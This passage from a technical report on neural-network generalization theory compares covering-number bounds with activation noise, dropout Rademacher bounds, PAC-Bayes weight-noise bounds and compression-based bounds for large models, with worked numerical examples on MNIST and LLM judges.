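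Covering each layer of a network separately can fail to cover the whole network, even when every layer is simple. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani give an example with two steps. The first step multiplies an input x between 0 and 1 by a weight w between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.1, the weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover this class. The second step is the single function 1/y, so one function covers it. Together the steps compute 1/(w·x). At x = 0.5, this is 200 for w = 0.01 and 2,000 for w = 0.001, and it grows without limit as w approaches 0, so no finite list of functions covers the combined class.

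The problem also occurs when outputs are bounded. Suppose the first class contains every function that moves each number by at most 0.05, so the identity function alone covers it at ε = 0.05. Suppose the second step is a threshold that outputs 0 or 1. If all n sample points lie within 0.04 of the threshold, a function in the first class can move each point to either side of it. The combined class therefore produces all 2ⁿ labellings, whereas thresholds alone produce at most n + 1.

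### What the noise does

In both examples, the second step magnifies small differences left by the first. Gaussian noise between the steps limits this. With noise, each input leads to a distribution of outputs, and Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani compare these distributions by their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If two functions send an input to points a distance D apart, adding noise of standard deviation s to each coordinate gives distributions with

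total variation distance ≤ D/(2s)

No later step can increase this distance, because any event in the later outputs is also an event in the earlier ones. This is called the *data processing inequality*.

In the first example with x = 0.5, the weights 0.001 and 0.002 give inputs to 1/y of 0.0005 and 0.001, so without noise the outputs are 2,000 and 1,000. With noise of 0.05, the two distributions are within 0.005 of each other, so the probability of any event, such as an output above 1,500, differs by at most half a percentage point.

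The same limit holds for a whole stack of layers. Suppose we approximate each layer by one from a finite list, with an error of at most ε in total variation distance. The errors add up from layer to layer, whereas in the spectral bound each later layer multiplies them by its norm. The sizes of the lists multiply, so their logarithms add. The proof then averages the network's output over the noise. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, two distributions within ε of each other have averages within ε in each coordinate, so the result is an ordinary cover of the averaged network.

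Noise helps only if the first step is simple at the scale of the noise. In the threshold example, noise of 0.5 keeps the average output between 0.43 and 0.57 for every point, so the class can hardly fit random signs. Noise of 0.001 would leave the class almost as flexible as before, because the first step can move each point by 50 times that amount independently of the others. A neural layer has far less freedom, with a covering number that grows only like a power of 1/ε, so very small noise can be enough.

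### A bound without weight norms

The harder part of the proof is covering a single sigmoid layer with unbounded weights. A sigmoid unit with huge weights acts almost like a threshold, and two thresholds, however close, can disagree on inputs that lie between them. But if the layer's input is already noisy, it rarely falls into a very narrow gap between two thresholds. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani approximate any noisy input distribution by a mixture of Gaussians, cover the layer's behaviour on such mixtures, and use the noise on the layer's output to turn this into a cover in total variation distance.

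Images enter the first layer without noise, so that layer needs an older kind of cover, which depends on the sample size n. Leaving out some smaller logarithmic factors, the result for the averaged network is

log N(ε) ≤ W₂·log(K₂/(ε^1.5·s²)) + W₁·log(K₁·n/(ε·s))

W₁ is the number of weights in the first layer, W₂ is the number in all later layers, and K₁ and K₂ depend on the network's shape. The size of the weights does not appear in the formula. Unlike the scores of the linear recurrent network, a sigmoid unit's output stays between 0 and 1, so it cannot become arbitrarily large relative to the noise added to it. Larger weights in the next layer amplify the signal and the noise together.

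The noise appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing it by a factor of ten adds about 4.6 to log N for each later weight and 2.3 for each first-layer weight.

### How many images the bound would need

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani compared bounds on MNIST. Their baseline networks had three hidden layers of 250 units each, with 323,500 weights in total. They measured each bound by its NVAC, the number of examples at which it would stop being vacuous. To calculate it, they imagined copying the training set, with the trained network unchanged, until the training loss plus the bound on the generalization gap fell to 1. The training loss is a ramp loss with γ = 0.1.

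Their calculation uses Dudley's entropy integral, which combines covers at many values of ε. They simplify it to the condition n ≥ 36·log N(ε)/ε², where ε is a tenth of the difference between 1 and the training loss. When that loss is close to 0, this becomes n ≥ 3,600·log N(0.1). The middle column of the table uses this condition, and the last column uses the simple formula for R above with ε = 0.01.

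| Standard deviation of the noise | NVAC, published method | NVAC, simple formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38 billion | 21 million |
| 0.05 | 43 billion | 24 million |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 107 billion | 61 million |
| 10⁻²⁴⁰ | 940 billion | 540 million |

With noise of 0.05, the published method requires about 720,000 times the 60,000 images in MNIST, and the simple formula requires about 400 times. Most of the difference comes from constants in the entropy integral, which is designed for classes whose covers grow quickly as ε shrinks. The covers here grow so slowly that a single small ε works better than the integral.

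The bound is still vacuous at MNIST's actual size. For 60,000 images and noise of 0.05, the published method bounds the gap by about 150 and the simple formula by about 18, while the measured gap was below 0.02. More noise would not fix this. Even the simple formula gives a non-vacuous bound only if log N is below 30,000, or less than 0.1 per weight, and noise of 0.05 gives more than 30 per weight. Raising the noise to 1, the whole range of a sigmoid unit's output, would barely lower that figure.

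The other bounds in the comparison have larger NVACs. The next best also depends on the number of weights, but includes the logarithm of the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit. If that sum is about 200, the bound's NVAC is about 700 billion images. A bound based on pseudo-dimension, which extends counting labellings to real-valued outputs, has an NVAC of about 4 × 10²² images.

The bounds that multiply norms also have very large NVACs. For a network with 1,500 units per hidden layer, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani report that the norms alone contribute a factor of about 10⁹ to the spectral bound and 10⁵³ to an older norm-based bound. With the other factors included, the spectral bound needs at least 10¹⁸ images, if their average squared length is at least 1, and the older bound needs about 10⁸⁰. The noise bound needs about 9 × 10¹¹. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani find it interesting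 that bounds that count weights work better in such large networks. They put the number of weights at about 5 billion, but the layer sizes they give imply only 5.7 million, which makes the result less surprising.

They left out PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, some of which are below 1 at realistic sample sizes. Their reason is that these methods first find a good model and then certify it, without fully explaining why the first step works.

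### Noise too small for a computer to register

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani report that noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻²⁴⁰ is enough to make their bound tighter than the others. By their formulas, the threshold seems to be nearer 10⁻¹⁹⁰ if the weights entering a unit add up to about 200, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

In double precision, a computer stores about 16 significant digits, so adding noise smaller than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, such as 10⁻¹⁸, to an activation of 0.3 leaves the stored value unchanged. In single precision, noise of 10⁻²⁴⁰ is rounded to zero before the addition. A network with such noise makes the same predictions as one without it, so its training error, test error and the gap between them are also the same. Yet for noise of 10⁻¹⁸, the published method gives an NVAC of 107 billion, compared with about 700 billion for the best competing bound, an improvement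 that comes from the proof because the network has not changed.

Tiny noise can affect the proof so much because a uniform convergence bound must hold for every network in the class, including those with weights around 10²⁴⁰ and those that store information in the hundredth decimal place of an activation. Noise stops these networks from working but has little effect on ordinary trained ones.

Finite precision allows an even simpler argument. If each of the 323,500 weights is a 64-bit number, there are at most 2^(64 × 323,500) different networks. The logarithm of this number is about 14 million, so the bound for finite classes falls below 1 at about 7 million examples. That is fewer than the noise bound requires at any noise level in the table, but still 120 times the size of MNIST.

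Larger noise does affect the predictions, but accuracy on both training and test images hardly changed with noise of up to 0.2 on each activation. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani averaged the outputs of 1,000 noisy runs, as in their theorem, which covers the averaged network. Averaging removes much of the harm that noise did in the linear recurrent network, where the theorem applied to the errors of single noisy predictions.

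### Recurrent networks and long sequences

Noise makes a much larger difference to the theory of recurrent networks. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2023), in *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity*, study networks that apply the same block of sigmoid layers at each of T steps in a sequence. The block has w weights of any size. Inputs are bounded, every unit receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, and the final score is an average over the noise. For a fixed ramp loss and fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed to come close to the best network in the class is at most of order

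w·log(T/s)

up to smaller logarithmic factors. Without noise, they prove that some architectures need at least a constant times w·T examples.

If sequences grow from 100 steps to 10,000, the lower limit for noiseless networks grows 100-fold. With noise of 10⁻¹⁸, log(T/s) rises only from 46 to 51.

Earlier upper bounds unrolled the network into T separate layers and counted the complexity of each one, even though all the layers share the same weights. With noise, the shared block needs to be approximated only once, with an error of ε/T in total variation distance. Using this approximation T times gives a total error of at most ε. The finer accuracy increases the bound only logarithmically in T, and the list of blocks does not grow with each repetition.

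Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani argue that the logarithmic rate is also more realistic for ordinary recurrent networks, since noise below machine precision effectively doesn't change them. A counting argument supports this. A class that can fit every labelling of w·T sequences must contain at least 2^(w·T) different networks, so with w weights, each weight needs about T bits. With 64-bit weights, the natural log of the number of different networks is at most about 44w, however long the sequences are. For long enough sequences, the lower bound therefore requires more precision than real computers have.

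### Dropout

Dropout is a more familiar kind of noise, which randomly sets units or weights to zero. Gao and Zhou (2014), in *Dropout Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, bound the complexity of a network with k hidden layers that keeps each unit with probability ρ. Their result multiplies an ordinary product-of-norms bound by a factor of the same form as the one for randomly firing units:

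ρ^((k+1)/2)

The same factor applies if the network drops weights instead of units. If it drops both, the factor is ρ^(k+1).

The proof follows the random signs back through the layers, as in peeling. Each layer passes a signal on with probability ρ, so a signal gets through all k + 1 stages with probability ρ^(k+1). The complexity depends on the square root of an average squared length, which halves the exponent to (k + 1)/2. Earlier analyses found a reduction proportional to ρ, which did not improve with depth.

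The reduction, which Gao and Zhou call exponential in depth, is modest at ordinary settings. With three hidden layers, keeping 90% of the units multiplies the bound by 0.81. Reducing it a thousandfold would require dropping about 97% of the units. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani likewise argue that this bound improves on conventional ones only when the noise is substantial. They say the same of a later bound by Wang and colleagues (2019), which also combines norms with the dropout probability.

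The modest reduction in the bound is partly due to smaller scores, because Gao and Zhou's networks do not compensate for the missing units. Common implementations divide the surviving activations by ρ to keep their average the same. For ReLU networks, doing this at all k + 1 stages changes the factor to ρ^(−(k+1)/2), so dropping half the units in a network with three hidden layers makes the bound four times larger. The theorem covers the error with dropout switched on, but most networks switch it off for prediction.

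### ReLU units and transformers

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani's theorem for sigmoid layers extends to any activation function that is bounded, never decreases and has a finite Lipschitz constant. A ReLU with a cap on its output would qualify. An ordinary ReLU does not, because its output is unbounded, and they leave that case to future work. With unlimited weights, a ReLU layer can make its outputs so large that noise of a fixed size no longer matters, as in the linear recurrent network. Extending the theorem to ReLUs would probably require either limited weights or noise that grows with the activations.

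Recent covering-number bounds for transformers, the networks behind current language models, limit the weights and add no noise. *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) bounds log N for one two-layer design by the number of parameters times a logarithm that contains M²⁶, where M is the largest value any parameter may take, so raising M tenfold adds about 60 to log N per parameter. For a network with more parameters than training examples, this bound has the same problem as the sigmoid bound on MNIST. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) instead covers each transformer block using spectral norms and Schatten norms, which combine all the factors by which a weight matrix stretches its inputs along different directions. This can make the bound smaller for matrices that stretch strongly in only a few directions.

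## Noise added to the weights

Adding noise to the activations of sigmoid networks improved a uniform bound, which still had to hold for every network in the class. When we add noise to the weights, we replace the trained network with random copies, each with fresh Gaussian noise added to the trained weights, and bound only their average error. A few bad copies hardly change this average, whereas a single bad network in the class can ruin a uniform bound.

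### Bounding an average

A PAC-Bayes bound compares the cloud Q with a distribution P, called the prior, which the analyst fixes before seeing the data. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence K of Q from P, as in the bound for data-dependent classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every cloud Q satisfies

average gap over Q ≤ √((K + log(n/δ))/(2(n − 1)))

For a single fixed network, Hoeffding's inequality makes large gaps so rare that the average of exp(2(n − 1)·gap²) over samples is at most n. The prior P does not depend on the sample, so the same bound holds when we also average over networks drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, for all but a fraction δ of samples, the average over networks alone is at most n/δ. Finally, the average of any quantity over Q is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential over P, so the proof never takes a maximum over networks.

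For Gaussian clouds, K has a simple form. Suppose the prior is centred on the starting weights w₀, the cloud is centred on the trained weights w, and both have standard deviation s in every direction. At a point v, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities is (‖v − w₀‖² − ‖v − w‖²)/(2s²). When we average over the cloud, the noise adds the same amount to both squared lengths, so it cancels and leaves

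K = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2s²)

Without the logarithm, the bound on the gap is ‖w − w₀‖/(2s√n), which does not contain the number of weights. The Rademacher bound for linear models has the same form, with the margin γ in place of the noise s.

### An intermediate amount of noise is best

Suppose a linear classifier starts at zero and ends with a weight vector of length 10, and each of its 10,000 training examples has length 1 and a margin of 2. Noise of standard deviation s on every weight changes each score by a Gaussian amount with the same standard deviation, so the training error of the cloud is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −2/s. The table uses δ = 0.01.

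| Noise s | K | Training error of the cloud | Bound on the gap | Guarantee on test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.000 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| 0.25 | 800 | 0.000 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.023 | 0.056 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.159 | 0.036 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.309 | 0.029 | 0.338 |

More noise always lowers the bound on the gap, but beyond a certain point it raises the training error by a larger amount. The best guarantee is about 0.074 and occurs near s = 0.84. An analyst who chooses s after training must divide δ among the candidate values, which loosens the guarantee only slightly.

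In a deep network, the right amount of noise depends on how quickly the training error rises as the weights move away from the solution. A network in a flat region, where nearby weights give almost the same training error, can take more noise, which makes K smaller.

### The first informative bounds for large networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first bounds below 1 for networks with many more weights than training examples. They built on Langford and Caruana (2001), who measured how far each weight of a tiny network could move before the training error rose by about one percentage point. That method fails for large networks, where changing a single weight usually has no visible effect.

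Dziugaite and Roy instead adjusted all the noise levels together by gradient descent. They first trained ReLU networks in the ordinary way to tell the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 training images. They then minimised the PAC-Bayes bound, with a smooth loss in place of the classification error, by adjusting the centre of the weight distribution and a separate noise level for every weight. Each of the 200,000 steps used a fresh draw of the noise. They centred the prior on the random starting weights and gave it one noise level for all weights, chosen from a grid fixed in advance.

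Centring the prior on the starting weights gave much better bounds than centring it on zero. Dziugaite and Roy explain this by symmetry. Exchanging two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, so many distant settings of the weights give the same function. The random start already favours one of these settings, and training seems to stay near it.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | K | Test error after ordinary training | Test error of the cloud | Bound on the cloud's test error |
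| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.179 |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.170 |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.186 |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 0.201 |

The bounds hold with probability 0.965. They are five to six times the cloud's test error, and even looser as bounds on the gap. The smallest allows a gap of 0.133, while the measured gap is about 0.006. But K is less than 0.02 per parameter for every network in the table, whereas the activation-noise bound for MNIST had a complexity of more than 30 per weight.

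Part of the improvement comes from a sharper form of the theorem. Let q be the cloud's training error and p its risk. Then

q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (K + log(n/δ))/(n − 1)

This limits p more tightly when q is close to zero. For the first network in the table, the square-root form would give about 0.245 instead of 0.161.

For comparison, Dziugaite and Roy calculated upper limits of 26 million to 187 million on the VC dimension of the same networks. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of networks can label in every possible way. Even its exact value would not give a useful bound, because it is at least roughly the number of parameters, and a bound based on it needs more examples than that.

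They also tested a Rademacher bound based on a path norm, which adds up the products of absolute weights along every path from input to output. For a network with one hidden layer and pixel values up to 1, this bound can be below 1 only if the path norm is less than about 11 times the margin. Ordinary starting weights exceeded this limit, so they started with weights 400 times smaller. The bound still rose above 1 within the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below chance. A penalty on the path norm brought the bound below 1 only when the penalty was strong enough to leave a training error of 20–30%, and even then the bound was no lower than the error rate of guessing.

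For the network with 600 hidden units, random labels raised K to 201,131 and the PAC-Bayes square-root bound on the gap from 0.22 to 1.35. The cloud's actual gap rose from about 0.006 to 0.39, so the difference between the bound and the gap grew from 0.21 to 0.96, but their ratio fell from roughly 35 to 3.5. The bound rose partly because the optimisation failed. A cloud identical to the prior would have K = 0, an error of about 0.5 and a guarantee of about 0.52, but the optimiser stopped at a cloud that still fitted 89% of the random labels.

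### Compression instead of noise

Later weight-noise bounds for image networks are much tighter, mainly because they train the centre of the prior on part of the data. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) collects several such results. For a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a prior trained on 70% of the images, the bound was 0.167 and the test error was 0.149. Testing the prior's central network on the remaining 18,000 images gave a bound of 0.156. This direct test also gave a tighter bound on most of the other datasets, so the weight noise contributed little to these guarantees.

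For language models, the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds of 2026 use no weight noise. They replace the cloud of networks with a single network h, and use a prior P that gives higher probability to networks with short descriptions. K is then log(1/P(h)), or about 0.7 for each bit of h's description. Wilson applies this compression bound to CIFAR-10.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) studied models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that label chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. They kept the pre-trained weights fixed and trained a small update, so the bound's complexity term counts only the bits needed to describe the update. Standard LoRA updates needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest dataset, BeaverTails, and their bounds were vacuous on every dataset. LoRA-GT, a far smaller update, gave bounds of 0.169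 to 0.226 on the error rate for BeaverTails, but its test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

The smallest LoRA-GT update for an 8-billion-parameter model takes only 80 bits. For an update of that size, the bound adds at most about 0.011 to the training error with the roughly 300,000 examples in BeaverTails, and at most about 0.21 with the 792 examples in the smallest dataset.

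Rounding the weights has the same tradeoff as adding noise to them, since coarser rounding shortens the description but can raise the training error. On average, Lamb and colleagues got the best bounds with 2 bits per weight on their two small datasets and 4 bits on the two large ones, where extra bits add less to the bound.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives accuracy guarantees for a model with 4 billion parameters that learns from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The complexity penalty in the theorem depends only on the final network, not on how much computation was used to find it. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a large update first, used it to train a tiny one, and rounded the result to five levels. The guaranteed accuracy is within 6–11% of the measured accuracy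 and 9–51% above the original model's. A standard LoRA update to the same model gave only vacuous bounds, even at the smallest rank.

In both studies, the pre-trained model is part of the prior, so it adds nothing to the bound. The bounds explain why a small adjustment to that model generalises, but not how its billions of weights became useful. They hold only if the model was not pre-trained on the examples used in the bound. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no overlap between those examples and the pre-training data.

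### From the noisy network to the deployed one

Weight-noise bounds apply to a network that draws new weights for every prediction, which roughly doubled the test error in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments. A compression bound covers the network someone would use, provided it is the compressed version.

As in the linear recurrent network, the noise-free error of a linear classifier is at most twice its noisy error, because the noise moves each score symmetrically. A deep network's score need not vary symmetrically around its noise-free value, so the noise-free network could misclassify an input that almost all its noisy copies classify correctly. The average error of the noisy copies therefore does not bound the noise-free error unless the network is smooth.

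Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, turn the smoothness requirement into a bound. For each example, let D be the loss of the central network minus the average loss of the cloud. Then

gap of the centre = average gap of the cloud + (expected D − average D on the training set)

This is an identity, and it rearranges Negrea and colleagues' surrogate argument with the cloud as the surrogate. A PAC-Bayes bound controls the first part. The second is the generalisation gap of D, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound it with the Rademacher complexity of the class of all functions D whose centre has length at most r:

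R(D) ≤ √π·r·s·√(β²J + ℓ²H)/√n

Here ℓ bounds the slope of the loss, and β bounds how fast that slope changes. J measures how strongly the network's scores respond to small changes in its weights, and H measures how quickly that response changes.

The theorem requires both the loss and the activation function to be smooth. It therefore uses a smooth loss that lies above the classification error, and it excludes ReLU. It also assumes the same noise level for every weight, whereas Dziugaite and Roy adjust the level for each weight separately. The noise again has two opposite effects. A larger s lowers the PAC-Bayes term but raises R(D).

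With two classes, a linear model, inputs of length 1 and a loss between 0 and 1, the two main terms are

r/(2s√n) + 2βrs/√n

The best noise level is s = 1/(2√β), which gives a bound with a main term of 2r√β/√n. The main term of the plain Rademacher bound is 2rℓ/√n. For a loss shaped like the logistic curve, √β is 0.31 and ℓ is 0.25, so the plain bound has the slightly smaller main term.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues report that their bound is tighter than a Rademacher bound for linear models with moderate weight norms, but much of this advantage seems to come from constants. For ten classes, 100,000 examples, inputs of length 1, a weight norm of 2 and δ = 0.05, their formula with s = 0.25 bounds the gap by 0.23, while the Rademacher bound they compare it with gives 0.45. The Rademacher bound falls to 0.25 with the smaller confidence term from the theorem at the start of this report.

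The new bound and an earlier margin-based bound by Biggs and Guedj were both vacuous for networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST. To compare the two, Lemire Paquin and colleagues evaluated the formulas as if there were 6 billion or 100 billion training images. They also replaced some worst-case quantities with the largest values seen during training, so these figures are not guarantees. Making the network ten times wider multiplied the new bound by 1.9 or 2.4 and the older bound by 5.7 or 2.9, depending on the learning rate, while the test error fell slightly.

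Penalising a simplified version of the quantities J and H during training with large batches raised a convolutional network's CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 78.8% to about 81.5%, but did not make the bound informative.

### What the success says about Rademacher bounds

For the linear classifier with ten thousand examples, the two approaches give almost the same bound on test error. The best PAC-Bayes guarantee for the cloud is 0.074, so the noise-free classifier has a test error of at most 0.147. A Rademacher bound with γ = 2 gives 0.10 plus a confidence term of 0.049, or 0.149.

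Averaging also fails to give a useful bound for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. As with the bound for data-dependent classes, noise large enough to make the complexity term small also dominates the scores. If every weight gets the same amount of noise and the prior is centred on zero, no noise level brings the PAC-Bayes guarantee below 0.5.

The evidence for averaging over noisy weights is stronger for deep networks. Dziugaite and Roy's bound for a network with three hidden layers was 0.20, while bounds that multiply the norms of the layers are usually vacuous by a wide margin. Adding noise to the trained weights rarely produces a network in which every layer stretches its input as much as possible. However, their comparison with the path norm was uneven, because they measured the path norm from zero but centred the PAC-Bayes prior on the starting weights. The 2026 bound that measures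 the path norm from the starting weights stayed below 1 on an easier MNIST task, and it applies to the network without noise.

The compression results do not rely on averaging. Each one holds for every describable network at once and gives each network its own allowance for the gap between training and test error, based on the length of the network's description. This is a form of uniform convergence in which including complex networks does not loosen the bound for simple ones. The ordinary Rademacher theorem gives every network in a class the same allowance, and analysts can vary it only by dividing the class into smaller ones, as they do with a sequence of norm limits. The success of compression is stronger evidence against using weight norms to divide classes of large networks than against bounding many networks at once.
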